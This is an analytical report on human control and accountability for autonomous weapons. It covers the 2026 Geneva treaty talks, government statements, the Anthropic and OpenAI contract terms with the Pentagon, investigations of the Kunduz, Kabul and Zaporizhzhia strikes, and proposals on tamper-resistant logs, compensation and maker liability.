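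The American delegation refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The American wording concerns only the commander's conduct, while "human control" also concerns the commander's power over the weapon. For example, a commander might honestly and carefully conclude that a valley road is empty, then launch a drone that nobody can recall. If a family drives into the valley ten minutes later, the commander has shown good faith and care but no longer has control.

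The United States gave three reasons for its position:

1. The existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, in applying distinction, proportionality and precaution.
2. Fixed standards would handicap forces whose enemies ignore them.
3. Commanders, operators and those who review weapons already remain accountable.

American delegates also repeated their objection to a single threshold for every weapon. A defence against incoming drones may need less human input when it fires than a loitering munition in a city. This is a good argument against requiring approval of every engagement, but a phrase that begins with "context-appropriate" already allows for such differences. The actual disagreement is over whether people must have control at all, and whether the rule should bind states.

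The second reason is stronger, because a binding rule would not restrain an enemy who refused to accept it, and a force that gave up speed could lose soldiers. But it is a weaker reason to reject limits that put a force at little disadvantage, such as a search area and a time limit, which American forces set anyway.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what the expert group should do next. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a proposal.

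Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed the fastest timetable, with twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol, meaning a binding addition to the convention, in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the question, suggested fifteen days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, with the draft protocol due in 2028. In late October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on these weapons.

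The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons, according to Jurist.

The meeting ran past its end into Saturday morning. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who favours a treaty, followed how the proposed task changed:

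| When | What the expert group would do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or else "consider and formulate", a protocol, or else an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
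| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The majority gave way on both terms. The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write a text, and the member states will decide afterwards whether it is binding.

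Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable, because the group must now produce a text, but Russia or the United States can block any version. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to seek them outside the convention. They could then define human control as strictly as they wished, but some of the countries with the most powerful armies would probably not join, as happened with the landmine treaty.

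That week, the states argued mostly about verbs and legal form. They did not settle whether a human must approve each engagement, and the majority had not asked for such a requirement.

### British, American and Chinese statements

A 2022 policy paper from the British Ministry of Defence, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The involvement required varies with the context. People may supervise the strike as it happens, but the ministry is unusually frank in acknowledging that setting limits beforehand can sometimes be enough. "Involvement" is weaker than "control", because someone who sets a drone's search area and then loses the link has been involved but can no longer control the drone.

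The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, used stronger words on 30 November 2026, when he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement that covers human oversight and the disclosure of incidents. The speech was about AI in general and did not change the policy on weapons.

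Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

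On paper, the Chinese phrase is stricter than the American one, and it uses the words that American delegates had refused in Geneva in March. However, China has defined the weapons it objects to very narrowly. A position paper it submitted to the Geneva talks in 2018 listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, act without human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed what humans expect of them. A drone with an off switch lacks one of these features, so China could object to "killer robots" and still build a drone like the one over the valley road.

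| Text | Type of requirement | Could the drone strike tanks on the road without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | Graded, by officials | Yes, after senior review |
| Senate committee draft | Accountability with supervision, plus a graded standard of judgement | Yes, if operators can watch and stop it |
| Geneva draft, March 2026 | Graded, but some control is always necessary | Perhaps, within tight limits |
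| American proposal in Geneva | Graded, by the care that people take | Yes, if the commander was careful |
| British policy | Graded | Yes, if limits set beforehand suit the road |
| Chinese summit account | Control, but undefined | Unclear |
| Bessent's account | Involvement, but undefined | Probably, because a human launched it |

None of these texts clearly requires a human decision before each engagement. Such a requirement may still be right, but its supporters cannot claim that governments have already accepted it.

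### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

The clearest attempt to rule out a type of autonomous weapon came from the AI company Anthropic. In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in a statement on 26 February. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be vital to national defence. He objected that current AI was not reliable enough and that the necessary safeguards did not exist. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable.

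Amodei's objection is narrower than Asaro's because it would weaken as the technology improved, while Asaro would object even to a perfectly accurate machine. It is unclear how much human involvement would have satisfied Anthropic. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) describes the company as insisting that a human remain in the "kill chain", but the chain has several steps, so a commander who draws the search area is in it too. Amodei's definition is more helpful, because the drone over the valley road selects and engages tanks alone. His exclusion would probably have kept Claude out of that drone, which for now puts Anthropic closest to the authorisation requirement.

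Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But the department would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions, and it argued that Anthropic's restrictions could endanger missions and soldiers.

There is a serious argument for letting the government, not its suppliers, set the limits on military AI. Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and a commander needs to know that software will still work in the middle of an operation. A supplier that interprets its own restrictions could refuse a use that both Congress and military lawyers accept. The argument is weaker because the law does not settle how many decisions a human must make, so a promise to use AI lawfully leaves that choice to the Pentagon. The term "human involvement" can also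 mean only that a person gave the launch order.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the agreement included the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force", which is an accountability requirement. The next day OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) published part of the contract, which is worded differently. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control".

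Because of that condition, the contract only repeats whatever duty of human control exists elsewhere. The directive requires appropriate judgement, and American diplomats deny that the law requires "human control". A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the clause forbids very little. The same sentence bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval. This comes closer to an authorisation requirement, but it also applies only if another rule already requires the approval.

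OpenAI also published a red line that has no such condition: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." This forbids using a model in a data centre to pick out a tank in the drone's video and order the strike. The contract forbids that only if some other rule requires human control, and the Pentagon could claim that the commander's launch order had already met any such rule.

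OpenAI relies on other safeguards to close the gap. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software, which it can update, and does not install them on weapons. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. This argument is convincing for a drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its link, but less so for one with a working link or a fibre-optic cable, which could take directions from a distant data centre. Protection would then depend on OpenAI's safety software and on whether its staff noticed this use.

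OpenAI also promises to keep its own security-cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop" to help the government and improve the system. Nothing in the published terms gives them the job of approving strikes, which is what supporters of the authorisation requirement mean by having a human in the loop.

OpenAI says that later policy changes cannot loosen the agreement, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. On 2 March OpenAI announced extra contract language on domestic surveillance and left the clause on weapons unchanged. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract, which would stop further use but would not hold anyone accountable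 for a strike that had already happened.

OpenAI believes its terms protect the same red lines better than Anthropic's original contract did, and it asked the Pentagon to offer them to every AI company. It also opposed the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatened Anthropic's government business. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, had ruled in Anthropic's favour and called the government's treatment of the company retaliation. By then, the $200 million contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon had collapsed. The ruling protected Anthropic's right to challenge government policy, but it did not oblige the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms or to have a human approve each strike.

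## Whether accountability is enforced in practice

Policies and contracts can specify who is accountable for a strike, but this has little effect unless someone enforces it. Governments have published little about deaths caused by drones that choose their own targets, so the best evidence comes from mistaken strikes that humans approved.

### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran the hospital and had given its location to the American military. US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the region, published its investigation in April 2016.

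The intended target was a building the Taliban had captured, about 400 metres from the hospital. The gunship's crew had not received a full briefing because they had taken off early to help troops on the ground. After evading a missile, they flew a wider circle, which made the sensors less accurate, and the target's coordinates led them to an open field. They then searched for a building that matched the description they had heard by radio and found the hospital. The American ground commander, who could see neither building, authorised the strike.

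About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. The headquarters had a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match. MSF phoned twelve minutes into the attack, and officers took another seventeen minutes to realise what was happening.

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) points out that lists of protected sites may not work well for attacks made at short notice, and that an infrared sensor may not pick up a coloured marking on a roof. Most of the Saudi-led coalition's attacks on hospitals in Yemen were made at short notice.

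The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. Central Command did not consider the attack a war crime, because nobody had known that the building was a hospital. Sixteen service members, including a general, received administrative punishments such as reprimands and removal from command, but none faced a criminal trial. The military paid $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury, and set aside $5.7 million for a new building.

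MSF considered the punishments far too light and asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a body created under Additional Protocol I. The commission needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan, and neither gave it.

### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

In August 2021 a suicide bomber killed thirteen American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, American drone operators followed a white Toyota for eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The commander of the team running the operation authorised a missile strike that killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

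The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley, at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times published an investigation that contradicted its account. The head of Central Command, General Kenneth McKenzie, said, "I am fully responsible for this strike and this tragic outcome."

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. He blamed confirmation bias, mistakes in carrying out the strike and poor communication, but found that nobody had broken the law. The drone's video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though Said thought someone watching at the time could easily have missed the child. He recommended assigning someone to challenge the team's assumptions. In December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice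 to punish no one.

McKenzie accepted responsibility and explained what had happened, but the Pentagon imposed no consequences on him or anyone else. The military therefore carried out one part of accountability without the other. It identified who had made the decision and investigated it in detail, but the investigation led only to new procedures and an offer of payment to the family.

### How typical these cases are

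Both cases show that a human can approve a strike, and investigators can know who approved it, without anyone facing serious punishment. They do not show how often this happens. Both involve the United States, which publishes more about its mistakes than many countries. Both also drew worldwide attention, so the military probably investigated them more thoroughly than it would an ordinary strike.

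The New York Times obtained a larger set of records in 2021: 1,311 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military judged 216 of the reports credible, or about 16%. None of the records included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action, and the military made fewer than a dozen condolence payments. A lack of punishment does not always mean accountability failed, since some of the strikes may have been lawful and careful, but it is hard to believe that nobody was careless in any of the 216 cases.

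Cyberattacks show a similar pattern. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) examines eleven incidents, including malware that cut power to part of Kyiv for an hour. Investigators were fairly good at tracing the attacks, but the attacks led to almost no legal consequences or compensation. Most cyberattacks cross borders, so the victims' government usually cannot reach the people responsible.

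### A test near Bakhmut and three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that autonomous drones had killed soldiers in Ukraine two years earlier. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the source as a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who spoke to the magazine at a Ukrainian embassy press event. According to Tom's Hardware, Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front line in "Terminator Mode". Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

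The evidence is limited because it comes from one man who sells drones, and nobody watched the strikes as they happened. Small Wars Journal treats the report with caution and adds that Ukraine's rules currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

If the account is true, the dead were soldiers and therefore probably lawful targets. Somebody should still have to explain the launch, because drones that attack everything in an area could also kill a wounded soldier or a farmer. An inquiry could establish who set the boundaries of the area, what they knew about it and whether the current rules applied in 2024. But Ukraine holds the records and has little reason to investigate a test that killed enemy soldiers.

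There is more evidence about the attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. That day RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported that a Russian strike on a petrol station had killed two people and wounded nine. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. A New York Times report on 24 August, based on the findings of Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, claimed that the drone had chosen its own target.

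Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the investigators' evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the fatal one flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage. One was not encrypted, so they could view its stored terrain images and code showing which kinds of targets the drone should recognise.

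A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone following a fixed route would not need an antenna either. The code is better evidence that the drone selected a target. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model, but this does not establish what the software did. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wrecks of two other drones, but the published article did not include the wreck of the one that killed the three civilians.

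The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station to find a propane tank, but it failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), a legal scholar asks who intended the civilian deaths, since the operators had chosen "a target category, not a victim".

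That question matters for a charge of deliberately killing these three people. But somebody chose to attack a petrol station in a city, where people were likely to be nearby, and would have to explain why it was a military target. An operator with a live video link might have steered around the building and hit the propane tanks, perhaps killing more people. Human approval of the strike would have protected the victims only if the approver had been willing to call it off.

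Investigators could try to identify the people who picked the petrol station, ordered the launch and trained the software. Holding them accountable is much harder, because they are presumably in Russia. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for senior Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid, but Russia does not recognise the court. It would be just as hard to hold those responsible accountable if a human pilot had flown the drone.

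### What would make someone answer

| | Kunduz | Kabul | Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who authorised the strike | Known to investigators | Known to investigators | Not publicly identified |
| Investigated by | US Central Command | US Air Force inspector general | Ukrainian officials and experts |
| Punishment | Sixteen administrative punishments | None | None reported |
| Payment to victims or families | $6,000 for each death | Offered | None reported |

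In all three cases, one of the warring sides conducted the investigation. A better system would name, before the launch, the person who must answer for the attack. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) compares this to aviation, which puts a named captain "between the checklist and take-off". The captain has something to lose and can refuse to fly. Such arrangements can fail, according to the paper, as when a captain at Tenerife ignored his co-pilot before two airliners collided in 1977.

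In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, the lawyer Khachatryan calls for identifiable people or teams to be accountable at every stage, from collecting training data to reviewing a strike. This would help if each person had a specific duty and the power to carry it out. Allies also need to agree beforehand on who is accountable, because their autonomous systems may operate alongside each other, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out. For example, one army's drone could strike a tractor that another army's sensor had labelled a tank.

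Investigators then need to know what the weapon sensed and what people had told it to do. For the drone over the valley road, the record should include:

- the image of the tractor, with the software's label and confidence;
- the version of the software and the conditions in which testers had tried it;
- the search area, time limit and permitted targets, and who set them;
- the last order that the drone received.

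Khachatryan wants these records to be tamper-resistant. One method is to give each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry then changes every later code, and an outside body that holds a copy of the latest code can detect the change. The method does not help if the force destroys the whole file or never recorded the information.

A drone that explodes usually destroys its records. It could send a small file just before impact, unless the enemy is jamming the link. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that in such missions it becomes impossible to verify what a drone detected, even afterwards. The force can still keep a copy of everything it loaded before launch. That copy would show who set the search area and which targets they allowed, but not why the drone misidentified, for example, a tractor as a tank.

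*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that a state could keep all the evidence international law requires without showing any of it to its legislature, an independent body or the public. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* asks for documentation that supports independent review. An opinion article, Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), calls for states to agree on who has the authority to investigate incidents. The Kunduz case supports settling this in advance, since states are unlikely to consent once an inquiry could embarrass them. Because governments will object that outsiders could expose military secrets, inspectors with security clearance could examine the records and publish only their findings.

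After the 2015 airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, the American military reprimanded people without proving a crime, and a force could treat a careless commander of autonomous weapons the same way. But if it punishes every honest mistake, people will hide near misses, and the incident repository that senators have proposed would receive fewer useful reports.

### Compensation without proof of fault

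Crootof proposes "war torts" for serious violations that no individual committed intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, even if nobody committed a crime. Under this proposal, the state that used the autonomous weapon would owe compensation, and victims or their families would not need to find a guilty programmer or officer.

American condolence payments are different, because the military decides whether to pay and how much. A duty to pay could also encourage states to test their weapons better, but only if the amounts were large enough. Suppose 1,000 drones make five mistaken strikes that kill two people each, and $500,000 of extra tests would halve the number of mistakes. Preventing those five deaths would save the state only $30,000 if it had to pay $6,000 a death, which is much less than the tests cost, but $5 million if it had to pay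 $1 million a death.

The proposal's main weakness is that taxpayers would pay, so it would hold the state accountable without requiring any identifiable person to answer. The family would also need a court or commission with power over the state. The Council of Europe's Register of Damage for Ukraine, which opened to claims in 2024, accepts claims from people who lost close relatives in Russia's invasion. It could record a claim for Tetiana Bubynets's death without establishing who programmed the drone, but it has no power to make Russia pay.

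### Liability of makers

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants companies to be liable for the weapons they build, and criticises the draft text in Geneva for giving them no responsibility. The attack in Zaporizhzhia shows why it matters which company is held liable. The Jetson Orin is a civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that Nvidia does not sell it in Russia but that resellers trade in it. Nvidia told the New York Times that it cannot track every device. It could perhaps do more to check its resellers, but the people who trained the software to find propane tanks had a far more direct part in the attack.

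A company that supplies targeting software to an army knows what the software is for and how well it performed in tests. Liability would give the company a reason to report bad results, but American law generally gives military contractors a defence against claims over faulty designs. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court set three conditions for this defence: the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not.

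The last condition fits Sparrow's view that programmers who warn the buyer about a weapon pass responsibility to whoever uses it. A company that hides a problem should answer for the result. Proving this may be difficult, because the mistake could date from training years before the strike. Responsible Statecraft quotes the law professor Laurie Blank, who calls this "temporal accountability collapse". Companies would need to keep their training images and test results for as long as the weapon remained in use.

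### Whether machine logs make inquiries easier

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that machine records are better evidence than human memory. After the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, investigators could correct the crew's mistaken recollections with the ship's recorded data. Video from the Kabul drone strike showed a child whom the drone team had missed.

If a force has kept the image and the exact version of the program, investigators can rerun the decision and change one detail at a time to find what caused a mistake, which they can't do with a person. If the program labelled a tractor in snow as a tank, for example, they can remove the snow from the image and see whether the label changes. They can also test the program on 1,000 other pictures of tractors. If it gets only one wrong, the strike may have been a rare accident, but if it gets 200 wrong, someone should have noticed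 the problem before launch.

This is a strong argument for keeping good records, but it applies equally to software that only recommends targets to a human. The argument also depends on the force handing over the image and the program. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators could read the code only because the Russians had left a computer unencrypted. An army that fears its drones will be captured will encrypt them, so outside investigators will need access to the copies it keeps at home.
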